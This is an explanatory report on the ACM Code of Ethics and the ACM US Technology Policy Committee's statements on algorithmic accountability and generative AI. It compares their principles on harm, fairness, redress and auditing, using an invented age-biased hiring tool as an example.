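# The ACM Code of Ethics and the US Technology Policy Committee's positions on algorithms and AI

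## The Code, the committee and the order of the texts

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society for people who work in computing. Its president in 2018, Cherri Pancake, described it in Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* as the world's largest organisation of computer scientists and engineers. It had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries that year, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. ACM publishes research, runs conferences and maintains a code of ethics for the profession. It also advises the US government on computing policy through a committee in Washington.

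ACM introduced its first code of ethics in 1966, according to its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*. It adopted a new version in 1992 (the 1992 Code) and another on 22 June 2018, the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct now in force (the Code). Since 2017, ACM's Washington committee, the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC), has published principles on algorithms and, later, on generative AI (software that produces new text, images and other content). USTPC describes these principles as consistent with ACM's code of ethics. That could mean that the committee derived them from the Code, or only that the two do not conflict. The standing of each text within ACM and the order in which the texts appeared partly answer this question.

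### What the Code contains and whom it binds

The Code has 25 principles in four parts, with guidance under each principle (ACM, 2018). The first part sets out seven general principles: contribute to society, avoid harm, be honest, be fair, respect creative work, respect privacy and honour confidentiality. The second part has nine professional responsibilities that are closer to daily work, such as competence, peer review, computer security and evaluating a system's risks. The guidance on evaluating risks calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. The third part has seven principles for leaders, defined broadly to include anyone with influence over a group. Leaders should, for instance, support policies that reflect the Code and take special care of systems on which society has come to depend. The fourth part has two principles on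 compliance. All four parts open with the words "A computing professional", so the Code deals with organisations mainly through the people who lead them.

The preamble states that the Code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". When several principles apply to one decision and conflict, the professional has to weigh them. The paramount consideration is the public good, meaning the interests of everyone whom computing affects.

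A fictional case in the booklet shows how this works. A web host, Rogue Services, shelters spammers and malware and ignores every request to stop. A team from security vendors and government organisations builds a worm to destroy the malicious services. Principle 1.2, on avoiding harm, allows intentional harm only if those responsible can justify it ethically and keep it to a minimum. Principle 2.8 allows unauthorised access if the professional has a compelling belief that it is consistent with the public good. ACM's ethics committee finds the worm's purpose compatible with both principles, but adds that the team should confine the worm to Rogue's systems and protect honest customers' data. The committee also concedes that the role of professionals in disrupting such services is "not settled". Because a code of this kind can rule out some conduct but often leaves more than one option open,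 a policy position can be consistent with the code without following from it.

The drafters chose this openness. Many commenters asked for exact definitions of "harm" and "public good", and the drafting group refused. It explained in Communications of the ACM, ACM's magazine, that social values change and that reflecting on such terms belongs to a professional's skill. It also declined to add principles for particular technologies such as artificial intelligence, on the ground that the right conduct in each field was "derivable from the general principles of the Code". This supports the idea of the Code as a foundation for more specific rules, although the group was writing about the conduct of practitioners and not about the duties of regulators. (Machine learning did get a sentence of its own in the end, the one on extraordinary care.)

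The drafters preferred "should" to "must" for a similar reason. The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. They wrote in Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics* that if two "musts" conflicted, a professional would violate the Code whatever she did, even if her action was justified.

The Code addresses all computing professionals, including students and teachers, but ACM can enforce it only against members of ACM or of its special interest groups. Members agree to abide by it. Under the enforcement procedures in place in August 2022, complaints must normally be made within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE) first decides whether a complaint falls within scope. Unless the member accepts an offer of remediation, ACM's chief executive or a delegate then conducts a preliminary inquiry, after which the COPE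 chair decides whether the member broke the Code and recommends a measure. Measures range from a letter of admonishment through bans on attending conferences or publishing to expulsion, which was the only penalty under the 1992 Code. A member who disagrees can have a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body, or in some cases before three of its members. The full Council must find a violation more likely than not, and three quarters of all its members must vote for both the finding and the sanction. Appeals went to ACM's president in 2022, but by November 2025 ACM had moved them to a separate Appeals Committee.

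An early 2023 article in Communications of the ACM reported that ACM had received five to ten complaints a year under the Code since 2018, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. According to the article, ACM cannot redress harm to individuals and can act only on violations of its policies. If a faulty lending algorithm denied someone a loan, for example, ACM could discipline a member who had broken the Code in building it, but it could not correct the loan decision and has no procedure against the bank.

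### The policy committee and its authority

USTPC dates from the early 1990s and was still called the ACM US Public Policy Council, or USACM, in 2017. According to a column that year in Communications of the ACM, it became prominent in the debates over cryptography and key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of an encryption key. A European committee, known in 2017 as EUACM, does similar work. By mid-2024 USTPC had around 200 members. One of its subcommittees deals with AI and algorithmic accountability, which means holding identifiable people or institutions answerable for decisions that an algorithm makes or informs. The committee's annual report for the year to June 2024 (ACM 2024) lists eleven policy documents, nine of which went to federal bodies, including the Copyright Office, the Food and Drug Administration and the White House science office.

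The two kinds of text differ in authority. The Council adopted the Code for ACM as a whole. USTPC may take policy positions, but it states in the annual report that they reflect its own analysis and not necessarily ACM's. ACM still takes part in approving the committee's documents. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee drafts a document, the wider committee comments on it, and the Executive Committee and ACM management give final approval. ACM's president (or a designee) and its chief executive are ex officio members of that Executive Committee.

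The operating procedures do not mention the Code, require no check of drafts against it, and give no seat to COPE, the body responsible for interpreting it. They therefore leave any use of the Code to the people who write a given document. The procedures date from January 2025, so they cannot show how the committee worked in 2017 or 2022. The annual report does not mention the Code either. In it, USTPC describes its positions as "firmly grounded in scientific and technology knowledge". The 2017 column, by contrast, listed the Code as a ground for recommendations, alongside scientific evidence and best practice.

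General members of USTPC must be ACM members in good standing, and ACM members have agreed to abide by the Code. The Code therefore binds them as professionals, although no rule requires them to derive a policy statement from it.

### How ACM revised the 1992 Code

The Council assigned the update of the 1992 Code to COPE, which set up an international task force under Don Gotterbarn, a computing ethicist. Gotterbarn and another member, Ron Anderson, knew the older text well. *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making*, which they wrote with Johnson and one other colleague, had explained its 24 imperatives to the profession. In September 2016 ACM (2016) asked the public for suggestions and promised "a simple update of The Code, not a wholesale revision".

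A first draft appeared that December in *Making a Positive Impact*, an article in Communications of the ACM. The task force argued that computers had moved from printing bills to helping decide who faces an audit and who receives a heart transplant. It also mentioned "accountable algorithms" as an idea that few people could have conceived in 1992. Two more drafts followed. The task force collected comments by email, on a discussion site and at conference workshops, and for the third draft it surveyed ACM members on each principle. The consultation closed on 10 February 2018.

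Some of the comments changed the text. Pancake recalled a weapons designer who worked for the government and asked whether the job itself violated the Code. In a comparison of the second and third drafts that ACM published, the task force noted that it had added wording on intentional harm to make clear that the Code does not prohibit defence work.

### Which code the 2017 statement refers to

The policy texts came out before and after this revision. The 2017 statement, USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), has seven principles for algorithms that make or inform decisions about people. EUACM endorsed it four months later, and the two committees re-released it jointly, according to *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) from ACM SIGAI, ACM's special interest group on AI. Its successor, the 2022 statement, is *Statement on Principles for Responsible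 Algorithmic Systems*, which has nine principles. Its two lead authors, Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022), wrote for both the US and the European committee. The committees' generative AI principles followed eight months later, going by the date in ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023).

| Date | Event | ACM code in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | ACM adopts the 1992 Code | 1992 Code |
| December 2016 | Task force publishes the first draft of a revision | 1992 Code |
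| 12 January 2017 | USACM issues the 2017 statement | 1992 Code |
| 25 May 2017 | USACM and EUACM re-release it jointly | 1992 Code |
| 10 February 2018 | Comments close on the third draft | 1992 Code |
| 22 June 2018 | ACM Council adopts the Code | The Code |
| 18 October 2022 | US and European committees issue the 2022 statement | The Code |
| 27 June 2023 | The same committees issue the generative AI principles | The Code |

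When USACM called its principles consistent with the "ACM Code of Ethics" in January 2017, it was therefore referring to the 1992 Code. The first draft of the revision had been public for about a month but was still open to comment, and the joint release in May came more than a year before the Council's vote. Only the 2022 and 2023 statements can be based on the current Code. There is no sign yet of another revision. ACM's description of its Appeals Committee, as of November 2025, refers to the Code without mentioning one.

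The difference between the versions of the Code matters for the comparison because some of the passages closest to USACM's concerns are new. In its first draft, the task force added a clause giving the public good priority over other considerations, and in the third it moved the idea to the head of the preamble. The Code's sentence on "some avenue for redress of grievances" is in none of the three drafts, so the task force must have added it in the last months before adoption. Redress is a way for a person harmed by a decision to challenge it and have the harm put right. USACM's 2017 statement already has a principle on redress, so USACM cannot have taken it from the Code's sentence.

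The case of transparency is less clear. Commenters on the second draft complained that it did not deal with algorithmic transparency. In response, the task force revised the guidance on honesty, which it believed would then cover technologies that are opaque even to their developers. The wording changed little. The guidance in the 1992 Code already called for full disclosure of a system's limitations, and the third draft added that a professional should be "transparent". The task force attributed this change to its commenters, and it did not name the 2017 statement as a source here or in the case of redress.

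### The people who worked on both

Some people worked on both the Code and ACM's policy work. Jeremy Epstein and Lorraine Kisselburgh sat on the Code's task force, and the 2022 statement credits them with comments and other assistance. Epstein also chaired USTPC before Larry Medsker, who was chair in 2024. Eugene Spafford served on the task force, belonged to the ACM Council in 2018 and had earlier chaired the policy committee. In 2024 he still held a permanent place on the committee's secretariat. The 2022 statement does not credit him.

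Jeanna Matthews, one of the statement's two lead authors and by 2024 the chair of USTPC's subcommittee on AI, appears in the 2018 booklet as a member of the ACM Council. ACM prepared the booklet for print at the end of August, so she may not have held the seat when the Council voted in June. These connections make it likely that several people behind the 2022 statement knew the Code well. They are weaker evidence that anyone based the statement on it, since neither lead author had served on the task force and the two contributors who did serve on it received the lightest form of credit.

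## How the statements and agency comments cite the Code

The Code could be a foundation for USTPC's positions in four senses. A position is consistent with the Code if it includes nothing that the Code rules out. A position cites the Code if the document stating it names the Code. USTPC recommends the Code when it urges someone else, such as a federal agency, to use it. A position derives from the Code if its drafters reasoned from the Code's principles to what they ask of companies or governments.

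A reader can check the first three in the texts. Derivation is harder to establish because it depends on how people arrived at what they wrote. The best evidence would be a numbered principle of the Code cited beside the demand that rests on it, or a drafter's account. Of the four, only derivation gives the committee a reason to reconsider a position when the Code changes.

### The wording of the three statements

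All three sets of principles contain the phrase "consistent with the ACM Code of Ethics", each time as an aside in a sentence about the principles' purpose. USACM wrote in 2017, when the 1992 Code was in force, that its principles were meant to support the benefits of algorithmic decisions while dealing with bias and opacity. Baeza-Yates and Matthews kept the phrase in 2022 but changed the purpose to "fair, accurate, and beneficial" decision-making. The generative AI principles repeat the 2022 sentence almost word for word and extend it to all AI technologies. Principles can be consistent with the Code even if their drafters did not consult it.

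The 2022 statement has the fullest description of the Code. A footnote describes the Code as meant to inspire and guide computing professionals, including students, "influencers" and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". It also paraphrases the preamble's remarks on the public good and on the guidance under each of the Code's principles. The footnote gives policymakers a general description of the Code but does not connect any part of it to the statement's nine principles.

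Neither the 2022 statement nor its 2017 predecessor has a footnote linking the principle on minimising harm to principle 1.2 of the Code, though such a note would have taken one line. The 2022 statement explains that minimising harm informs its other principles because it is "a core value of ethics", without mentioning the Code. Its footnotes address other points. One rules out projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from images of faces, and another suggests how developers could open their systems to outside testers.

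According to ACM SIGAI's summary, all nine generative AI principles come from the 2022 statement. The committees "derived and adapted" four of them and carried over the other five as originally formulated. They used a weaker word, "consistent", for the principles' relation to the Code, although they had used "derived" for the earlier statement. Habit may partly explain the choice, since the phrase was by then six years old.

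### A stronger claim and a drafter's account

In September 2017, Garfinkel, Matthews, Shapiro and Smith went further. Writing for USACM and its European counterpart in Communications of the ACM, they described the council's recommendations as "grounded in the ACM Code of Ethics". Read literally, this means the recommendations derive from the Code. But the phrase appears in a paragraph on USACM's history, reputation and independence from vendors, and it covers everything the council recommends, from voting machines to privacy. The column introduces the seven principles on algorithms two paragraphs later, without mentioning the Code there. The explanations of the principles are practical. For example, auditability requires logs because someone may need them to settle a dispute or show compliance with a regulation.

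The column proposes the seven principles themselves as a foundation for future law. It suggests that if policymakers decide to regulate, the principles could play the role that the Code of Fair Information Practices played for privacy. That code, which is unrelated to ACM's, is a short set of rules on handling personal data that became the basis for decades of privacy regulation around the world.

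Jeanna Matthews, one of the column's four authors and later a lead author of the 2022 statement, explained the purpose of the seven principles more exactly in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019). She wrote that the 2017 statement was meant to make human oversight possible, so that people could inspect a system and compare it with whatever ethical standards they held. It was not, she wrote, "a statement of specific ethics for systems". She explained in a note why it did not set out such ethics. She considered ethical principles for AI essential, but they raise the question of how to weigh the well-being of individuals against that of society or of other living things, which cultures answer differently.

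The 2022 and 2023 texts use the term "instrumental principle" without defining it. On this account, an instrumental principle requires something that is valuable mainly as a means to something else. For example, a record of an algorithm's decisions does no good by itself, but without it nobody can find out whether the decisions were unfair.

Matthews's article describes two cases that show the means in use. For years, courts in New York City denied defence experts access to the source code of FST, a program that matched DNA from evidence to suspects. The first expert to review the code, under a protective order, found poor software quality and undisclosed methods that discarded data which might have helped the defence. In Idaho, people who asked why their Medicaid benefits had dropped were first told that the formula was a trade secret. The state was later forced to make disclosures, which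 revealed incorrect input data and basic statistical flaws in the formula. Critics in both places would have needed the same access whatever their theories of justice.

On this account the Code comes in at a later stage than a foundation would. It is one of the standards that people might apply to a system once the 2017 principles have made the system open to inspection. Matthews used it in this way herself. She recommended that researchers lobby within their organisations with three documents: the Code, the 2017 statement and the Toronto Declaration, a text by Amnesty International and Access Now on equality in machine learning. She listed the three side by side and derived none of them from another. (Her reference for the Code links to the third draft and not to the text that ACM adopted.)

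Her description suits some of the seven principles better than others. Record-keeping is neutral, or nearly neutral, between ethical standards, but testing a model for "discriminatory harm", which the 2017 statement also calls for, requires some view of which differences in treatment are wrong. That view could have come from the Code or, just as easily, from anti-discrimination law. The statement calls on policymakers to hold institutions using analytics to the standards already applied to human decisions, which points towards existing rules.

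### What USTPC told federal agencies

An agency comment is USTPC's written response to a federal agency's public request for views. In August 2021, the committee recommended the Code directly in a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST was planning a framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI and had asked the public for information.

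In *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), USTPC quoted and fully endorsed NIST's description of the problem. NIST had written that "there is no objective standard for ethical values", because such values depend on the norms and legal expectations of particular societies, but that AI should still align with a society's core values and minimize harm. To these ends, USTPC urged NIST to consider, as appropriate, ACM's "benchmark" Code, which ACM had revised in 2018 with input from members worldwide. It also commended the 2017 statement, which it attached, and wrote that both documents could be of "foundational benefit" to NIST's work.

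This is the closest that USTPC comes to calling the Code a foundation, though for NIST's framework rather than the committee's own positions. USTPC presented the Code and the 2017 statement as two resources of equal standing. It did not identify a particular principle for NIST to adopt or explain how a code for individual professionals would translate into a framework for organisations. It also did not explain why an agency should treat one profession's code as a benchmark if ethical standards vary between societies. The wide consultation behind the Code may have been meant as the reason, but it was mainly with people in computing.

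The package also obscured which version of the Code the attached statement referred to. The statement appeared beneath a recommendation of the 2018 revision, so an official at NIST would naturally have taken its phrase about consistency to refer to that revision and not to the 1992 Code.

USTPC recommends the Code in similar terms on its website, calling it the profession's international "gold standard" in ACM's *Key Issues and Resources*. The entry is under the heading "Ethics & Computing", and the committee's work on algorithms has a separate heading.

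The later submissions on AI mention the Code less or not at all. When NIST followed up with a concept paper in December 2021, seven people, most of them members of USTPC's subcommittee on AI and algorithms, replied in a personal capacity. In *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*, Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough and based the case for government action on a market failure. Organisations buy automated systems to make their own decisions faster, and managing the risks to other people is costly and slows them down. The people at risk cannot inspect the systems themselves, just as they cannot test their own food or medicines. The six resources listed at the end include the 2017 statement, the 2017 column and Matthews's article, but not the Code.

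In March 2022 the White House science office was updating the national plan for AI research. USTPC's reply, *Comments in Response to RFI* (lead author Matthews, 2022), argued for tiers of scrutiny. The government would rank systems by their effect on individuals and society, with stricter requirements for testing, documentation and explanation in the higher tiers. Systems that affect life and liberty, or areas such as hiring, housing and credit, would need independent verification, audit trails and a retrospective analysis of each failure. A system's tier would not depend on the complexity of the algorithm or the size of the company.

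USTPC emphasized one of the plan's eight strategies in particular, which was to understand and address the ethical implications of AI. This would have been a natural place to cite the Code, but the committee instead recommended research into accountable system design and attached the 2017 statement. The submission mentions the Code only in that statement's phrase about consistency with it.

Later that spring USTPC commented on NIST's first draft of the risk framework, dated 17 March 2022. The comments repeat the proposal for tiers and the argument about market forces, and their wording on redress comes almost directly from the 2017 statement. They do not name the Code, although much of the criticism is about ethics. The committee objected that NIST treated the appropriateness of a system as a purely technical matter, "excluding the possibility of value or ethically based determinations".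 It wanted organisations to evaluate the ethics of a project early, separately from any risk assessment, because society's values may count against the project before anyone has built something to assess. The Code could have supplied criteria for this evaluation, but USTPC did not specify any. It referred to its August 2021 comment only as an earlier contribution.

In late 2023, ACM's *Response to US Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* cited the committee's generative AI principles once, to say that it shared some of the concerns of copyright owners, and then argued mostly for the other side. The committee argued that if the law required permission to train a model on a copyrighted work, a company offering a chatbot could treat this as an inconvenient cost of business, but a university researcher could not, because funders such as the National Science Foundation were unlikely to pay for contacting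 every owner. Research on detecting deepfakes or reducing computing's energy use might then have to rely on unrepresentative data, or stop. The committee acknowledged that this mattered to ACM because many of its members are faculty and students who do such research.

USTPC did not discuss the Code's principle on respecting creative work. A group of authors could cite that principle to argue for requiring permission, and USTPC could answer that the public good depends on open research. Both positions would be consistent with the Code.

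The definition of AI is a similar case. In March 2022 USTPC asked for "the broadest possible definition", so that oversight would cover simple decision systems as well as complex ones. In the copyright comment it warned that a definition written with chatbots in mind could also cover unrelated research. These positions are compatible because the first concerns scrutiny of decisions and the second concerns permission to use data. Reconciling them requires a judgement about consequences in each field, which the committee made without reference to the Code.

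| Submission | Where the Code appears | Other ACM texts cited or attached |
|---|---|---|
| To NIST on the planned framework, August 2021 | Recommended in the comment; named in the attachment | 2017 statement |
| By individual members on NIST's concept paper | Nowhere | 2017 statement, 2017 column, Matthews's article, August 2021 comment |
| To the White House science office, March 2022 | Only in the attachment | 2017 statement |
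| To NIST on its first draft, 2022 | Nowhere | August 2021 comment |
| To the Copyright Office, November 2023 | Nowhere | Generative AI principles |

The copyright comment was one of six submissions on AI that USTPC made to federal bodies in the year to June 2024, according to ACM's annual report. The others went to the White House science office, the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Election Commission, the Departments of State and Commerce (on the G7's principles for AI) and the Office of Management and Budget. A single comment on a specialised subject is weak evidence of how the committee argued in the other five.

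In 2021 and 2022, USTPC sent the 2017 statement to NIST and then to the White House with its seven principles unchanged, although ACM had replaced the 1992 Code more than three years earlier. If the committee regarded the principles as derived from the Code, one might expect it to have checked them against the new version and said so. It may have checked them privately and found nothing to alter, but the simpler explanation is that the statement did not depend on the Code.

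### What agencies and others took up

There is little evidence that the recommendation to NIST had much effect. The agency published its first draft seven months later, and USTPC complained in its line-by-line notes that the draft left too little room for deciding, on ethical grounds, not to build a system. If NIST had worked from the Code, which makes the public good the paramount consideration, the committee would have had less reason to complain.

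The influence of a single comment is hard to trace. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies operate, asked for comments on its draft guidance on agencies' use of AI. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) reports 208 written submissions. USTPC filed its submission on the last day of the comment period.

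The 2017 statement has a clearer record of use. According to ACM, the European Commission's top scientific advisers cited the statement's principles and a white paper by ACM's European committee in a report on cybersecurity policy. Readers who found the statement through that report would have seen the Code mentioned only in a single subordinate phrase.

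## Avoiding harm and being fair: the Code compared with the 2017 and 2022 statements

USTPC did not tie its principles on algorithms to particular parts of the Code, but the two could still agree in substance. Harm and fairness are the best topics for checking this, because both the Code and the statements cover them in detail.

### Harm, fairness and machine learning in the Code

In Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", ACM defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Its examples, each limited to cases without justification, are injuring someone physically or mentally, destroying or disclosing information, and damaging property, a reputation or the environment. The list is open-ended, and a lost chance of a job would fit the definition even though it is not listed.

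Under the Code, professionals should consider in advance who a decision may affect and how. If they cause harm unintentionally, they must undo or reduce it as far as possible, even if they were only doing assigned work. They must also report signs of risk in a system. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but the Code says that careless reporting can also do harm and that professionals should assess the situation first.

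Principle 1.4, "Be fair and take action not to discriminate", rules out "prejudicial discrimination" on grounds including age, disability, race, sex and "any other inappropriate factor". Fairness requires even a careful decision process to provide "some avenue for redress of grievances", so an accurate system can still be unfair if the people it rejects cannot challenge it. The principle also warns that technology may create inequities or deepen existing ones, which can happen without prejudice, and tells professionals to avoid building systems that "disenfranchise or oppress people".

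Principle 2.5, on evaluating systems, requires "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, those responsible should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. Professionals "must" report any issue that might lead to a major risk. The third draft used "should" here, which the task force generally preferred. Whether or not this was deliberate, the change to "must" made reporting one of the firmer duties in the Code.

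### What the two statements require

The seven principles of 2017 are awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. USACM addressed them to different groups. Everyone involved with a system, from owners to users, should know about its possible biases and the harm these can cause. Builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data. Institutions should routinely test their models for discriminatory harm, and they should answer for an algorithm's decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how it reached them. Regulators should encourage ways for people to question decisions and obtain redress. For auditability, USACM recommended keeping records of models, data and decisions but did not specify who should keep them.

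The 2022 statement has nine principles. In a news item from Clarkson University (2022), where she teaches, Matthews described them as building on the 2017 statement. Most of the earlier content remains under new headings. "Minimizing harm" combines awareness with testing, and "contestability and auditability" combines redress with record-keeping. The principles on legitimacy and competency, security and privacy, maintainability, and environmental impact are new. Under the legitimacy and competency principle, a system's designers need relevant expertise, explicit authorisation and a scientific basis for its use, and the people affected should regard the designers as socially legitimate.

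The 2022 statement also tightened some of the older principles. In 2017 USACM accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming a system could justify giving only qualified people access to the data. The 2022 statement keeps this exception but adds that organisations should not use it to limit third-party scrutiny or avoid repairing errors.

The numbers in the table refer to the principles of each text.

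| Subject | The Code | 2017 statement | 2022 statement | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of impacts | 1.2: consider effects on everyone affected | 1: know the possible biases and harm | 2: know the possible errors, biases and harm | Close match |
| Redress | 1.4: some avenue for it | 2: regulators encourage it | 7: regulators encourage it | Close match |
| Testing for discriminatory harm | 1.4 and 2.5: do not discriminate; evaluate impacts | 7: institutions test routinely | 2: organisations assess impacts routinely | Close match |
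| Origin of data | 1.6: understand it, for personal data | 5: builders describe it | 4: developers document their choice of data | Partial match |
| Explanation | 1.3: disclose capabilities and limitations | 4: explain procedures and decisions | 5: explain procedures and decisions | Partial match |
| Competence | 2.6: work within one's competence | None | 1: expertise, authorisation, legitimacy | Partial match, 2022 only |
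| Security | 2.9: build secure, usable systems | None | 3: security throughout the life cycle | Close match, 2022 only |
| Risks after deployment | 2.5: reassess, or do not deploy | None | 6 and 8: maintain; set conditions for suspension | Partial match, 2022 only |
| Environment | 1.1: promote sustainability | None | 9: report emissions and keep them reasonable | Partial match, 2022 only |
| Audit records | None | 6 | 7 | Statements only |
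| Institutional responsibility without explanation | None | 3 | 8 | Statements only |
| Public auditing strategies | None | None | 7 | 2022 statement only |
| Whistleblowing | 1.2 | None | None | Code only |
| Own judgement about taking the work | 2.6 | None | None | Code only |

Even where the Code and the statements closely match, they differ in who has to act. The Code requires fair decision processes to include redress but doesn't name anyone to provide it, while both statements give regulators the task of encouraging it. A professional would have to combine two of the Code's principles, one against discrimination and one on evaluating systems, to arrive at the testing that the 2017 statement calls for in one sentence. The 2017 column in Communications of the ACM is more practical still, recommending regression tests, checks of unusual cases and the red-team methods of computer security,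 in which testers try to make a system fail.

The demands found only in the statements concern what an organisation keeps, publishes or answers for, while those found only in the Code are for an individual whose organisation may be doing wrong. The division is not complete. In ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), the press release for the first statement, USACM's chair Stuart Shapiro said that the principles could not guarantee unbiased results but would keep computing professionals "on the lookout". He was describing the principles' effect on the Code's audience, although four of the seven are about institutions or regulators.

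The texts also handle opaque systems differently. Under the 2017 principle on accountability, an institution may use a model it cannot explain as long as it takes responsibility for the decisions. Principle 2.5 of the Code covers the earlier decision of whether to deploy a system at all if its risks are unpredictable. A company could therefore satisfy the 2017 principle and still fall short of Principle 2.5. The 2022 statement is closer to the Code on this point because it requires organisations to show that a system's risks are proportionate to the problem it addresses.

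### When the Code gained these sentences

The 1992 Code already prohibited discrimination, including by age, and had a principle on evaluating risks. But it had no general requirement for redress and did not mention systems that learn. Its nearest equivalent to redress was in the privacy guidance, which called for procedures to let people review their records and correct mistakes.

ACM's comparison of the second and third drafts shows what changed. The word "provenance", the name of one of USACM's seven principles, also entered the Code late.

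| Version | Redress | Systems that learn | Data provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 Code | No | No | No |
| First draft, December 2016 | No | No | No |
| Second draft, May 2017 | Only "due process" over access to important services | "Self-changing systems" | No |
| Third draft, December 2017 | No | "Self-changing systems" | No |
| The Code, June 2018 | Yes | "Machine learning systems" | Yes |

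The final change of wording on learning systems affects whether the sentence covers a model that a company trains once and then leaves fixed. The drafts might not have covered such a model because it does not change itself in use, but it is a machine learning system under the adopted text.

All three additions became public after January 2017, so if either group borrowed from the other, the task force borrowed from USACM. But the order of publication alone does not show influence, and each addition has other explanations.

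The task force reported in Communications of the ACM that ACM's ethics committee had been getting questions about artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics for several years before the first draft. It attributed the second draft partly to "growing concerns" about algorithms that emerge from machine learning rather than directly from a designer. The second draft told leaders of important infrastructure services to provide due process over access to those services, but the third replaced this with a call for fair access policies. The redress sentence may be a more general version of the dropped due process provision.

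The drafters sometimes named outside sources. Gotterbarn said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* that the privacy guidelines intentionally follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In Communications of the ACM, the task force also credited the philosopher John Rawls for its guidance on prioritizing the least advantaged when groups' interests conflict. It gave no comparable credit to USACM.

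The two projects also overlapped in time. According to ACM, USACM approved a working group on AI and algorithmic accountability in June 2016, six months before the first draft of the revised Code appeared, and that group initiated the 2017 statement. Two groups in one society working on the same problems could well have reached similar conclusions independently.

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

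An invented example shows how the texts address different parts of a problem. A company trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to screen applications. The model rejects 70% of applicants under 40 and 82% of equally qualified applicants over 50. Its data doesn't include dates of birth, but it has learned to use the year of graduation as a proxy for age. An engineer at the company discovers the gap three months after launch.

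Matthews describes how Amazon scrapped an internal recruiting engine that had downgraded graduates of women's colleges, and she warns that withholding a characteristic from a model does little good if other data can stand in for it.

Principle 1.2 requires the engineer to help undo or reduce the harm, even though she didn't intend it. Correcting the model would protect future applicants, but undoing the harm to past ones would mean reviewing the applications the tool has already rejected. She also has to report the problem. Principle 1.4 supports giving applicants a way to challenge a rejection. It is less clear whether the company has committed "prejudicial discrimination", since nobody meant to exclude older people. The passage on technology that deepens inequities fits the case better.

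She can't measure the gap without knowing the applicants' ages. This creates a conflict within the Code, because Principle 1.6 limits the collection of personal information to the minimum necessary and requires consent before anyone uses it for a new purpose. Matthews reports that the researcher Rich Caruana recommends leaving sensitive characteristics in the training data and removing what the model learned from them afterwards, because deleting them beforehand makes bias harder to detect and correct. An engineer who followed this advice would have to argue that fairness makes the extra data necessary, an argument the Code allows but does not settle.

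The 2017 statement puts most of the burden on the employer. The employer should have tested routinely for discriminatory harm, and it is responsible for the rejections even if it cannot explain how the model made them. It should also be able to produce records for an audit. USACM encourages the employer to publish its test results and explain individual decisions, but does not require either. The regulator should encourage a procedure through which rejected applicants can question the outcome. Policymakers should hold the employer to the standard that applies to human recruiters, so if a recruiter may not reject people for their age, the software may not do so either.

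The 2022 statement calls for earlier action, with developers carrying out an extensive impact assessment before deployment. This could have revealed the gap before the tool rejected anyone. The statement also says that, where possible, organisations should train systems on measures of actual performance and not only on past decisions that may have been discriminatory. For this company, that means data on how well employees did their jobs. However, a company that hired few older people has little data on how they perform.

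Hiring is also one of the areas where the committees want stricter transparency. The company should publish its auditing strategy so that applicants, researchers and public interest groups can suggest improvements. Once someone detects the problem, the company should document how it will fix it and under what circumstances it would suspend or stop using the tool. The statement sets no threshold for suspension, so a company that promised to suspend the tool at a gap of 20 percentage points could keep using it at a gap of 12 while working on a repair.

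### If the company overrules the engineer

If the engineer recommends suspending the tool and her manager refuses because it saves money, her first option under the Code is to press the matter internally. Under Principle 2.3, professionals must follow rules, including company policies, unless they have a compelling ethical justification not to, and they should challenge a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it. If internal channels fail, Principle 1.2 allows for whistleblowing. Principle 1.7, on confidentiality, permits her to disclose evidence that someone has broken the law or the Code, but only to "appropriate authorities", a term that would more easily include a labour regulator than a newspaper.

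She may also refuse to continue, because Principle 2.6 makes a professional's ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. The company can still assign a colleague and go on using the tool. If the manager is a computing professional, he too is acting against the Code, which calls it unacceptable to implement processes that deliberately or negligently violate its principles. ACM could discipline him only if he were a member, and it could not order the company to stop.

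The 1992 Code addressed this situation more frankly, acknowledging that an employer might not accept a professional's objection and that a contract or the law might still oblige her to proceed. It added that acting "against one's own judgment" did not relieve her of responsibility for the consequences. The task force kept much of this in its first draft but cut it from the second when it shortened the guidance for clarity. The adopted Code therefore leaves the engineer's judgement as the final guide and does not describe what happens when the employer disagrees.

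Neither statement has a principle on protecting employees who object. The statements offer another way to address the same problem, through applicants, auditors and outside testers. A rejected applicant, however, sees only one refusal and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The engineer can see the pattern but cannot compel anyone to act on it. Both statements call for records that make an audit possible when someone suspects harm, and her report to a regulator could raise that suspicion. The Code and the statements complement each other in this way, although neither statement describes the connection.

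### The call to suspend facial recognition

Engineers have raised objections of this kind. Matthews recounts that employees at Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft protested against proposed uses of facial recognition in criminal justice or the military. Some objected to the uses themselves, and others thought the technology was too inaccurate for such uses.

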